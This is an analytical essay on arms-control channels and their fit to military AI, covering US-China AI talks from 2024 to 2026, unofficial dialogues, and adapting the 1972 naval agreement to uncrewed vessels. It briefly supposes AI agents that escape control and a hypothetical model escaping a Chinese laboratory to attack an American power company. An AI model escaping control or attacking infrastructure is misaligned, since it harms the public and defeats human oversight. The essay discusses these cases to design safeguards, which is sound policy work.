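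Vaynman presents the Lahore Declaration of February 1999, in which India and Pakistan promised to work on missile notices, as a hedge of this kind. Relations had improved slightly, and both countries had changed leaders. But both had tested nuclear weapons nine months earlier, which gave them a reason to want such notices no matter who was in power.

If Vaynman is right, rivals can agree without trusting each other, but a government that feels certain of its rival's bad faith will not sign. This is less encouraging than the claim that talks are possible even when trust is at its lowest. Hotlines and launch notices may be an exception, because neither side has much to gain by cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline in 1963 without needing inspectors.

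### Tense years, calm years and cheating

In their War on the Rocks essay *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) reject the idea that arms control is possible only when relations are good. They chose examples to support their argument and did not code a full set of cases. Their example from a tense period is the 1987 missile treaty, and their examples from better times are SALT I in 1972 and the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which cut American and Russian nuclear forces. They add that India and Pakistan reached some of their confidence-building agreements during periods of relative calm.

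The 1987 treaty falls in a tense period or a calmer one depending on which year is considered. Negotiations began in 1981, and the Soviet delegation walked out in 1983, when relations were close to their worst. Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986, just after a round of spy arrests that Nelson describes as a diplomatic crisis, and left without an agreement. They signed the treaty 14 months later, when relations had improved. The case is good evidence that rivals can start talks amid hostility, but weaker evidence that they can reach an agreement while it lasts.

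Egel and Vaynman also argue that cheating need not prevent later agreements. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and it encrypted missile test data that it was supposed to share under SALT II. Many Americans wanted these violations settled before the United States signed anything new. The United States negotiated the 1987 treaty anyway, and the Soviet Union dealt with the violations only in 1989.

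An agreement can also remain useful while one side is breaking it. The Open Skies Treaty allowed unarmed observation flights, and the United States had been complaining about Russia's compliance since at least 2010. But according to Egel and Vaynman, information from those flights was critical to the American response in Ukraine in 2014. Governments could also share that information openly without exposing their spies or satellites.

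Their essay is too optimistic about one channel. In March 2021 they wrote that the Vienna Document's system of notices and inspections had endured despite soured relations. Eleven months later, Russia invaded Ukraine after refusing to explain its troop movements under that system.

### Fewer disputes, before and after

Few of these comparisons measure what happened after governments signed. *Arms control agreements*, a thesis from the University of Rochester, does so for treaties between 1816 and 1987. It compares treaties that control the level or quality of weapons with treaties that set humanitarian rules for fighting. Serious international disputes were less common after the weapons treaties than after the humanitarian ones. But such disputes had also been less common beforehand, and military spending had already started to fall. The treaties restrained spending for about three years,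 after which the build-up resumed.

Governments seem to have signed weapons treaties mostly when tensions were already low, and the calm that followed may have had other causes. This supports the sceptics' doubts about both when treaties are signed and what they achieve. A treaty signed in a quiet period is little evidence that rivals can cooperate when they most need to.

Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, compares more than 30 agreements over a century and points out that almost any failure can be called a success if the measure is whether it reduced the risk of war. For example, someone could call the 2014 Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine a success because they may have made a full Russian invasion less likely, even though Russia later invaded. Using a different measure, Lippert finds that agreements were much more likely to succeed when outside states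 or international organisations had a role. This may be because outsiders help agreements work, or because they prefer to join those that already look promising.

Nelson judged agreements partly by how long they lasted, and found that broad ones, with several kinds of terms, tended to outlive narrow ones. Alberque and colleagues concluded instead that modest launch-notice schemes last best. One of Nelson's main examples of a durable agreement was the 1990 treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, but Russia stopped applying it in 2007 and left in 2023. The narrow launch-notice agreement of 1988 is still in use. Broad treaties may cope better with changes in technology, but they also give a hostile government more to object to.

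### A sceptical century

The most thorough recent case against arms control comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, draws on the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, the 1928 pact renouncing war, limits on nuclear testing, and the American-Russian nuclear treaties up to New START. She argues that Washington has repeatedly made five mistaken assumptions:

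- trade and prosperity will make rivals peaceful;
- negotiating over weapons will itself improve relations;
- rivals arm mainly because the United States does;
- rivals reason as Americans do;
- rivals will keep their promises, or will return to them under pressure.

Dodge notes that Germany began violating the Treaty of Versailles as soon as it was signed, and that the Soviet Union greatly expanded its nuclear forces after the 1972 agreements. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the predicted arms race did not follow at once, and Washington and Moscow agreed to reduce their offensive forces. Dodge concludes that the United States would probably be safer without arms treaties of the usual kind. If it does negotiate, she wants a "red team" of internal critics to challenge its assumptions.

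Dodge agrees with Egel and Vaynman that treaties often survive violations, but she explains it differently. Egel and Vaynman think a flawed agreement may still be worth keeping, while Dodge thinks elected leaders play down violations because they have staked their reputations on the treaty. Both explanations are plausible, and we cannot distinguish between them by counting surviving treaties.

Dodge is also clearly right to reject the signing of an agreement as a measure of success. By that measure, the warning centre that the United States and Russia agreed to set up in 2000 would count as a success, although it never opened. But she uses her own cases to illustrate errors, which gives them the opposite bias from a list of famous channels, so they cannot show how often arms control fails. They also do not show how many missiles Moscow would have built without the 1972 agreements.

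Her standard is whether an agreement leaves the United States and its allies stronger against their rivals. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) treats advantage as one of three defensible aims, alongside disarmament and stability, and describes how the Nixon administration pursued several of them at once in 1972. How valuable a military channel looks depends heavily on which aim is chosen. A call that prevents an accidental clash makes both countries safer but gives neither an advantage, so someone who wants an advantage would consider it nearly worthless even though it would look valuable to someone who wants stability.

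| Work | Cases | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson | 43 negotiations involving the United States, 1945–2010 | Whether they produced an agreement, and how long it lasted |
| Vaynman | About 225 agreements since 1713, and pairs of states that signed none | Whether states signed, and how much monitoring they accepted |
| Egel and Vaynman | Chosen examples, mostly since 1972 | Whether agreements were possible and still useful after violations |
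| *Arms control agreements* | Treaties, 1816–1987 | Military spending and serious disputes |
| Lippert | Over 30 European agreements on conventional forces | Whether agreements succeeded, and how much they delegated to other states or organisations |
| Dodge | Chosen treaties since the First World War | American and allied security against rivals |

### From treaties to telephone lines

Most of this evidence concerns limits on weapons, which require more of a government than a hotline does. Lippert's definition excludes hotlines. Vaynman includes them among confidence-building measures, but her dataset covers only written agreements, so regular calls between two commanders would not appear in it. Nelson's list includes the hotline and the naval agreement, but not the risk reduction centres of 1987, the launch agreement of 1988 or any of the Chinese-American channels.

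A record of signed agreements also doesn't show how much each one was used. The Chinese-American defence telephone link, agreed in 2008, would count as one agreement whether officers called each other every week or never answered.

The counts are moderately encouraging about whether talks are possible. Rivals have signed many agreements without trusting each other, and negotiations that begin usually succeed, including those that deal only with transparency. Channels require smaller concessions than arms limits, so rivals should find them easier to agree on. But agreements are rare overall, and the Rochester thesis suggests they tend to come in quieter periods. The counts give little reason to expect a new channel between governments certain of each other's hostility.

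Comparisons across many agreements provide almost no evidence on whether military channels are useful. The Rochester figures on disputes cover treaties rather than channels, and the decline in disputes began before governments signed the treaties. A proper test would take similar pairs of rival militaries, some with a channel and some without, and compare the share of their encounters that were dangerous. Navies and air forces hold much of the necessary data in their incident reports, but they would have to release records of routine encounters as well as dangerous ones.

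## Talks on military AI so far

American and Chinese officials have held talks about AI since 2024, and private experts from the two countries have done so since 2019. Diplomats, trade officials and presidents have held almost all the official talks. As far as is publicly known, the Pentagon and the PLA have never held a session on AI.

### Two refusals

The Pentagon twice asked the PLA to discuss AI risks, and both times the PLA kept the subject off the agenda, according to Gregory Allen's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* (CSIS, 2022). Allen had previously been director of strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which was then the Pentagon's main AI office. The US government had never mentioned the requests or refusals in public, although they were not secret.

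Prominent Chinese figures had been calling for such talks. Zhou Bo, a PLA senior colonel, wrote in the New York Times in 2020 that the two countries would almost certainly need more rules on AI. Fu Ying, a senior member of China's legislature, published similar appeals. In a 2021 position paper quoted by Lonergan, China warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and damage "strategic mutual trust".

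Allen's explanation is that China was already getting what it wanted. Calling for dialogue improved its reputation, and holding talks would have had drawbacks. The United States was also publishing a good deal about its efforts to make military AI safe, so the PLA could learn about them without offering anything in return. Meanwhile, US officials knew very little about how the PLA tested its systems or who was responsible for preventing accidents.

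Beijing does not seem to have answered Allen's account directly. The account comes from one American participant, who gives neither the dates of the requests nor any reason the PLA offered. But it is specific, and Chinese officials could easily have denied it.

Other explanations fit the same facts. China was cutting back military contacts of every kind from 2019, so the PLA might have refused almost any new subject. It may also have had weak testing procedures that it did not want to reveal. Coe and Vaynman think states avoid inspections for fear of this kind of exposure. If the cutback in contacts had been the only obstacle, AI should have come up once the two militaries resumed regular talks in late 2023. No session on AI has become public, which suggests that the PLA was reluctant to discuss AI in particular, unless Washington stopped asking.

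Allen also argues that China's diplomats are a poor substitute for its officers. The PLA belongs to the Communist Party, not the state, so the foreign ministry cannot easily speak for it. This matters for the later talks because the PLA was not visibly involved in any of them.

### Geneva, May 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed to hold government talks on AI. The delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department, led the Chinese side. His delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the internet regulator. Neither government announced that any military officers had taken part.

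Each side published its own account. The Americans called the exchange candid and constructive, and said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, which Washington had said beforehand it would not negotiate. Both mentioned the risks of AI, but each was mainly worried about something the other was doing on purpose. They would have had more in common if they had discussed accidents.

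The two governments did not hold a second session before Biden left office in January 2025, though no crisis or public quarrel had ended the talks. An American election was approaching, and the governments had not set a date for the next meeting. The 1972 naval agreement, by contrast, requires a meeting every year.

### The nuclear sentence of November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on November 16, 2024. According to the American account, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese account included both points, so each government has published the commitment in its own name.

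Washington probably gave up nothing by agreeing to the statement. The Biden administration had already promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France had made similar commitments. In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. China's agreement was therefore what was new. Russia has not joined the statement.

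The Chinese and American promise not to automate nuclear launches is little evidence of what either government intends. Neither can inspect the other's command software, and a government that secretly planned to automate a launch would have been just as willing to make the promise. It may still have some value, because a Chinese or American officer who opposes automation can now cite a promise by the head of state.

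It also doesn't address the more likely danger, which is that a human leader has full control of the decision but is badly misinformed. This could happen if an officer passed on a false warning from an AI system, as in the example based on the 1983 alarm. Lonergan makes a similar point about AI that becomes part of military decision-making without ever taking over the launch of nuclear weapons.

### Washington, September 2026

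AI returned to the agenda in 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi met three times. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* found it uncertain how much the newly announced channels would achieve.

Economic officials took the next step. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes exchanges on AI during trade consultations. The Americans proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Lonergan quotes Bessent as saying that the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

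*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House then published a fact sheet announcing a dialogue and an incident channel. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (Yonhap, 2026) quotes the relevant passage, and Lonergan and Wu give the main Chinese wording. The table compares these texts with the accounts of Lima and Shenzhen.

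| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use them | The same |
| Military AI, November 2024 | Develop it prudently and responsibly | The same |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue | They "can continue their dialogue on AI" |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits, and jointly prevent misuse and abuse |
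| Incidents, September 2026 | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A communication mechanism for AI-related incidents |
| Human control, September 2026 | Nothing in the passage on AI | AI "must be kept under human control" |
| Human control, November 2026 | Spoken remarks about military decisions | AI should always stay under human control, with nothing specific on military decisions |

The American and Chinese governments use different names for the subject. Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, while Chinese officials still write "AI". American officials seem to use the two terms interchangeably. The difference would matter if SI covered only the most powerful models, since a drone with modest software can also start a crisis.

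China's "continue" links the dialogue to Geneva, while America's "established" presents it as Trump's creation. But Chinese officials have not been consistent. CCTV News, part of China's state broadcaster, reported that the commerce ministry had called the September exchange the two countries' first dialogue on AI.

The more important difference is that the Chinese text in September had a sentence on human control and the American passage on AI did not. That sentence is so broad that it applies equally to chatbots and missiles, and it gives the PLA no specific duty. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

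### What counts as an incident

Officials have said little about how the incident channel would work. A week before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to create it so that each could promptly warn the other of serious incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that they were still setting it up. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had publicly said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

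Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by a social media account linked to Chinese state television, gives the fullest account of the open questions. People close to the Chinese negotiators said that time had been very short in September, so both sides had left the details for November. The article suggests that they would need to agree on:

- what makes a risk "major", and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control;
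- which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and with what information;
- what happens if one side fails to report.

Negotiators settled similar questions for missile launches in 1988, but they are harder to answer for AI. A missile launch is a single visible event, while a model may misbehave for weeks before anyone notices, and its developer may disagree with the government about whether it misbehaved.

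Most of the examples officials give are civilian. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that in September the two sides wanted a common understanding of risks such as AI agents that escape control. If a Chinese naval drone misread a situation and fired on an American patrol boat, that would also be an AI incident affecting national security. But the people who negotiated the channel work on trade and finance, so they would not know where the drone was supposed to be and could not order the rest of its squadron home. An officer on the defence telephone link would be better placed to explain, but the PLA would have to let someone answer the call.

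The channel could still be useful for incidents that start outside the armed forces. If an AI model that escaped from a Chinese laboratory attacked an American power company, the Pentagon might suspect the PLA. A quick warning from Beijing would make that mistake less likely, and satellites could not provide the same information.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific summit of November 18 and 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

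- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes;
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions";
- neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The US Navy's Phalanx gun can find and shoot down an incoming missile without anyone approving the shot, because a sailor would be too slow. This would break the first version of the rule but not the others. China has similar guns. If the presidents agreed to the first version, both navies would have to switch off a defence they have relied on for decades, so Bessent probably meant one of the narrower ones.

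Even those are loosely worded. A general who orders an operation is "involved" in it even if autonomous drones later choose every target. The 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons is much clearer because it refers to a single decision.

Neither government included the understanding in the written statements it released after the talks, Voice of America reported in November. China's account did include the broader line that the two countries should always keep AI under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). That line is compatible with what Bessent described but doesn't confirm it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

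An unwritten understanding between presidents has some value. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect it, and Xi chairs the party commission that commands the PLA, so his word carries more weight there than any diplomat's. But neither Chinese nor American officers can look up what Xi agreed to. If the two militaries interpret the understanding differently, each may later accuse the other of breaking a promise that the other did not think it had made.

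### Did the November exchange take place?

The September texts included a promise of another exchange on AI by November. Bessent had said senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss the risks and the incident channel. Xinhua reported that Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on September 28 that China was ready to continue the intergovernmental dialogue.

The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, so the promised exchange took place if it simply meant their meeting, as Yonhap had suggested in September it might. There is no public sign of a separate working session. EconoTimes still described the talks as due on November 17. The caption on Gilad Abiri's essay for the Chinese outlet Caixin (2026), published five days after the summit, gave November as the date of the next dialogue and did not mention that it had been held. Officials may have met quietly, but neither government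 appears to have published a date, a list of delegates or a result.

There is also no evidence that officers took part in the AI talks. American and Chinese officers were talking to each other that November, but in a separate series of meetings. Their crisis communication working group had met in Washington at the start of the month.

### The unofficial dialogues

Unofficial dialogue, often called Track II, brings together private experts and retired officials who report to their governments but cannot commit them. On military AI, these talks began before the official ones and have lasted longer. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began their dialogue in October 2019. John R. Allen, a retired Marine general who then headed Brookings, and Fu Ying led the early meetings. Other participants have included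 former defence officials, retired officers, scholars and people from technology companies.

In early sessions, the group considered what AI-enabled weapons should never attack and how much human supervision they need. It also worked on a shared glossary of AI terms, which matters because the two governments use the word "autonomous" differently.

Pentagon policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. China used a much narrower definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons in a July 2022 working paper for the United Nations. It counted a weapon as unacceptable only if it was lethal, operated with no human intervention at all, could not be switched off, killed indiscriminately and could learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that selects and attacks targets on its own but accepts an order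 to return is autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, but it would not be unacceptable under China's. An American and a Chinese general could therefore both promise never to use "unacceptable" autonomous weapons while referring to almost entirely different weapons.

This helps explain a contradiction that Gregory Allen complained about. China told the United Nations that it supported a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons, though not on developing them, while Chinese companies were advertising weapons with autonomous lethal functions abroad. But China's 2018 position paper had already listed similar characteristics for lethal autonomous weapons in general. If the ban covers only machines that nobody can stop, the advertising may not contradict China's position, but the ban would prohibit very little.

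It is difficult to show that the Brookings dialogue has influenced either government. Its participants discussed human control of weapons for years before Biden and Xi made their nuclear statement. But the United States, Britain and France had already adopted the same principle, and American officials were pressing China on it directly, which is enough to explain the statement. The talks may have made the idea more familiar in Beijing, but showing that would require a Chinese official's testimony or a document that repeats the group's language. Brookings' more recent *Advancing human control of military AI*, by an American and a Chinese author, proposes steps on acceptable uses of AI in national security.

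Two Cold War cases show what clearer evidence looks like. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from both blocs. In September 1962 participants discussed sealed, automatic seismic stations that could detect underground nuclear tests. That December, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept a few such stations on Soviet soil. The two governments never installed them, because their 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests, but the scientists' idea had clearly reached a head of government within three months. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and by July American scientists were running seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Two years later, officials from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Gorbachev's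 change of policy probably mattered more than the scientists did, but they had shown that such monitoring was practical.

Other unofficial groups have worked on AI. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation, has brought American, Chinese and other experts together to draft a code of conduct for AI in military systems. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023, with the knowledge of the American and Chinese governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have gathered leading Chinese and Western scientists since 2023. The last two deal mainly with the dangers of advanced AI in general, and only in passing with armed forces.

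These groups have kept talking through periods when the PLA would not, including the months after August 2022. That is some evidence that experts can have useful conversations even when trust is low. It is weaker evidence about officers, because a professor can discuss a hypothetical failure without revealing how a real system works, while a serving officer who knows the real system may not be able to discuss it at all.

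### The wider forums

Larger meetings have produced principles that many countries accept, but never all three of the main military powers together.

| Text | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| American political declaration, 2023 | Wrote it | Did not join | Did not join |
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Not invited |
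| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2024 | In favour | In favour | Against |

The political declaration commits its supporters to general good practice, such as testing systems properly and training the people who use them. More than fifty governments have joined, most of them American allies and partners. REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started. At the REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document.

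The trend is discouraging. In 2023 Washington and Beijing both endorsed the call to action in The Hague, which was vague and committed them to little. By 2026 neither would endorse the latest version. The 2024 UN resolution passed with 159 votes, but it mostly provided for collecting governments' views. A year later the United States joined Russia in voting against a separate resolution on autonomous weapons.

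However, agreement in such forums does not reliably predict what two rivals can do privately. The United States did not join the A Coruña declaration in February 2026 but agreed to a bilateral dialogue with China seven months later. Large summits also do not give one navy a way to tell another that its drone has malfunctioned.

### Washington and Moscow

The American and Russian militaries have held no publicly known talks on AI. The two governments came closest in 2021, when they created a working group on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects" as part of their talks on strategic stability. The group's title was broad enough to include AI, but Washington suspended the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine.

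The two countries could now discuss military AI in either the high-level military dialogue they agreed to restore in Abu Dhabi or the dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin announced in November 2026. Russian diplomats discussed military AI with China in Beijing in early 2024, but Russia and China are partners, so we can learn little from this about talks between rivals.

The absence is striking because the United States and Russia have the most experience with channels of this kind. They kept exchanging missile notices through a war in which they supported opposite sides. Russia is also using AI-enabled drones in Ukraine, which gives it more recent combat experience than either the United States or China. It may regard that experience as too valuable to discuss.

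### The four tests applied

The Chinese-American talks are only weak evidence that hostile states can agree to talk. Biden and Xi agreed to the first official session as relations recovered from their low point of 2022 and early 2023. Trump and Xi agreed to the second series at a summit where, in Wu's words, Trump was "remarkably warm" to his guest. The two countries were still rivals, and Washington was still tightening restrictions on Chinese companies in November. But when the Pentagon asked the PLA directly for talks during a colder period, the PLA refused twice.

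The dialogue has not yet faced a crisis, so it is unclear whether it would stay in use during one. The precedent isn't good, because the Geneva series stopped after a single session in fairly calm conditions. The new incident channel also depends on the same economic officials who negotiate over tariffs and chips, so a trade dispute could close it as easily as a dispute over Taiwan.

Washington learned from the 2024 statement that Xi was willing to endorse human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which he had not done before. Satellites could not have revealed this, but the statement gave no information about China's actual systems. The incident channel is not known to have carried any messages.

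Nobody has counted dangerous incidents, so it is not yet possible to say whether they have become less common. The Chinese article on the November agenda argues that a record of cases requires a system of notices, and that without such a record there is no way to see how the risks develop. A working channel might therefore at first increase the number of known incidents, as each government hears about failures that the other would previously have kept to itself.

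## How far the older designs fit AI

No crisis has yet tested the talks on military AI, so the case for them rests largely on an analogy with earlier arms-control channels for ships and missiles. For the analogy to hold, rivals must be able to see the behaviour a rule covers, and work out afterwards what happened and who was responsible. The people using the channel need some control over the equipment. The rules must also stay relevant as the technology changes, and they are easier to check when military equipment looks different from civilian equipment.

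### Ships, missiles and AI

An uncrewed patrol boat and a program that advises a general may both use AI, but a rival can watch only the boat.

| | Warships | Long-range missiles | Uncrewed craft | AI in headquarters and warning centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a rival see it? | Yes | Silos and launches, yes | Its movements, but not its software | Hardly at all |
| Can a rival recognise an incident and tell who caused it? | Usually | Usually, within minutes | It can see a dangerous move, but not whether anyone intended it | Only from what commanders do next |
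| Is the technology also civilian? | Yes, but warships look different | Yes, but space rockets now look different | Yes, and many drones look the same | Yes, and the software may be the same |
| Who operates it? | An officer and crew on board | Specialised military units | A distant operator, software or a contractor | Staff officers, often with a company's software |
| How fast does it change? | Over years | Over years | Overnight, with a software update | Within weeks or months |

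Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied attempts to limit 24 weapon technologies. Limits nearly always failed when a technology was hard to tell apart from its civilian version and widely used across the armed forces and the economy. Drones, cyber weapons and satellites belong to this group, and Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join it. The one agreement in the group, the 1972 ban on biological weapons, has serious verification problems.

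A technology can move out of this group, or at least become easier to identify. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for satellites and missiles, so the United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By 1971 the missiles were in underground silos and space rockets had grown larger, so American analysts could easily tell them apart. In her earlier article with Coe, Vaynman credited better satellites with making the first missile limits possible. The newer explanation gives more weight to changes in the rockets. If it is right, a navy could make its uncrewed craft easier to identify by building or deploying them differently.

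Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that inspectors under the 1987 treaty could distinguish two outwardly identical missiles by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument shows what an AI system will do, and methods for reading the inner workings of such systems do not yet provide evidence that experts would generally accept. Fujimoto and Benz also note that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. A defence ministry that has to explain a failure may therefore need to ask its supplier first.

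Even identifying the owner of an uncrewed craft can be difficult. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report by the retired American submarine officer Thomas Shugart, notes that several countries may have bought the same model. A contractor may also operate the craft for a navy, as Saildrone has done for the US Navy in the Persian Gulf.

The older naval designs fit uncrewed craft fairly well, because each side can see most of what matters. They fit badly where software advises commanders or watches for attacks, since a rival may learn of an error only when forces start to move. In such cases, the most useful older design is probably still the launch notice, which helps whether a person or a program interprets the radar data.

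### An uncrewed vessel approaches a destroyer

Suppose an American uncrewed vessel in the Barents Sea is three nautical miles from a stationary Russian destroyer and heading straight for it at 20 knots. It will arrive in nine minutes. It may be gathering intelligence, its navigation software may have failed, or it may be carrying explosives, and there is no crew for the Russian captain to ask.

It is doubtful whether the 1972 naval agreement covers an uncrewed vessel. Dimri, writing on the legal rights of warships, quotes the UN law of the sea convention's definition of a warship, which requires a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. Washington could argue that an officer ashore commands the vessel, but Moscow would not have to agree. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, finds the same gap in the Pacific navies' signalling code and apparently in the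 Chinese-American rules of 2014.

Some of the 1972 rules would work unchanged if both sides agreed to treat the vessel as a ship. The commitments in the table come from Raynova's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016), the Federation of American Scientists' summary and the U.S. Navy's 2008 instruction, which includes later additions.

| Rule | Without a crew | What to add |
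|---|---|---|
| Keep well clear and obey the ordinary collision rules | Works, because both sides can see the vessel's course | Lights, sound signals and legal duties for uncrewed vessels |
| Do not hinder the other side's formations | Works if the software can recognise a formation | A minimum distance |
| Do not endanger or "embarrass" a ship under surveillance | Fails, because it depends on a captain's judgement | A minimum distance |
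| Do not aim weapons in a simulated attack | Works for visible guns, but not if the vessel itself is the weapon | A ban on heading straight for a ship inside the minimum distance |
| Do not fire flares or launch objects dangerously towards the other side | Works | Nothing |
| Do not light up the bridge or injure people with lasers | Has little purpose, since nobody is on board | A ban on blinding cameras and other sensors |
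| Do not interfere with communications | Works, and matters more | Explicit protection for the link to the operator |
| Signal intentions by flag, light or radio | Fails unless a distant operator can answer | Automatic broadcasts and a signal for loss of control |
| Give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities | Works | Notice of areas where autonomous craft will operate |
| Report incidents through attachés and review them yearly | Works, but no crew can give its account | An agreed extract from the vessel's log |

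Setting a minimum distance would reopen the 1971 dispute, when the Americans refused to accept one. The negotiators chose general rules instead, which captains could interpret, but a programmer needs a number. The US Navy would have to choose one for its own software anyway, and would face an awkward decision about whether to tell the Russians. Russian captains who know that the vessel always turns away at 1,000 yards can steer it wherever they like by approaching it, but if they don't know, they may mistake a normal approach for an attack.

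Signals are a harder problem. The Russian captain can call on the usual emergency radio channel, and an operator ashore may reply if the link to the vessel is working. If that link has failed, the vessel could still broadcast automatically that nobody controls it. Shugart proposes such a message for craft that have "gone rogue". Ordinary ships already show two red lights at night when they cannot manoeuvre properly.

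An attacker could fake that message to get an explosive boat closer. The two navies could reduce this risk by agreeing that anyone in danger may disable a vessel that sends it. The message would then be more credible, because an honest owner would lose a machine that was already out of control, while an attacker would be giving the destroyer permission to fire on its boat.

### The drone lost over the Black Sea

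On March 14, 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters dumped fuel and flew in front of an American Reaper drone before it went down in the Black Sea. The United States said one of the fighters also hit the drone's propeller, which Russia denied. According to Shugart, the Russian manoeuvres would have broken the 1972 agreement if the drone had been a crewed aircraft.

A wider definition that covered drones would probably not have prevented the incident. Shugart's CNAS report concludes that confidence-building measures were unlikely to have done so, because nothing stops a state that wants to break an agreement. The harassment was deliberate, though the collision may have been an accident. Covering drones would have given the Americans a clearer basis for complaint at the yearly naval meeting, if the two navies were still holding one.

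The incident also provides little evidence about autonomy. A person was flying the Reaper remotely, so nobody had to wonder whether software had chosen its course. It is better evidence of what happens when a machine is lost instead of a pilot. The dispute over the Reaper faded, whereas the Hainan collision of 2001, which killed a pilot, led to an eleven-day standoff. Shugart argues that uncrewed craft can ease tensions in this way because governments can accept losing them. But a pilot may take risks with a drone that he would not take with a crewed aircraft, which could make collisions more common, though less dangerous.

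### What the proposals would reveal

Most of the detailed proposals come from Shugart and from Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 paper for CNAS. Nearly all of them adapt something older.

| Proposal | Older design | What a side has to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| An autonomous incidents agreement | The 1972 naval agreement | Outward behaviour, which a rival can see anyway |
| Notices of tests or deployments | The 1988 launch notices | Where and when the craft will operate |
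| Marks, lights or broadcasts that show autonomy | Ships' lights and markings | Whether a person or software is in control |
| Exchange of testing practice | American openness about how lawyers review new weapons | Procedures, but not results |
| Areas closed to autonomous or armed craft | Demilitarised zones | Little, though it may look like giving up a claim |
| An incident line | Hotlines and the naval attaché channel | That a system failed, and perhaps why |
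| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft | Limits on nuclear forces | Which craft carry them, if the rival wants proof |

The autonomous incidents agreement is the most promising, because a rival can judge how a craft behaves without seeing its code. Horowitz and Scharre compare it with prize law, the old rules for capturing ships in wartime, which bound captains who spent months out of contact with their governments. Prize law broke down in the First World War because submarines could not follow it without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack. A rule requiring every autonomous craft to broadcast its position would probably fail in wartime for the same reason, although navies might follow it in peacetime.

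Without an agreement, a government could announce how its craft will behave, for example that they will shoot only if shot at first. If every navy did this and meant it, the result could be stable. But Shugart's CNAS report lists such instructions among the things a rival cannot readily check, and adds that a rival may provoke a craft to learn how it is programmed. A declaration could therefore encourage the encounters it was supposed to prevent.

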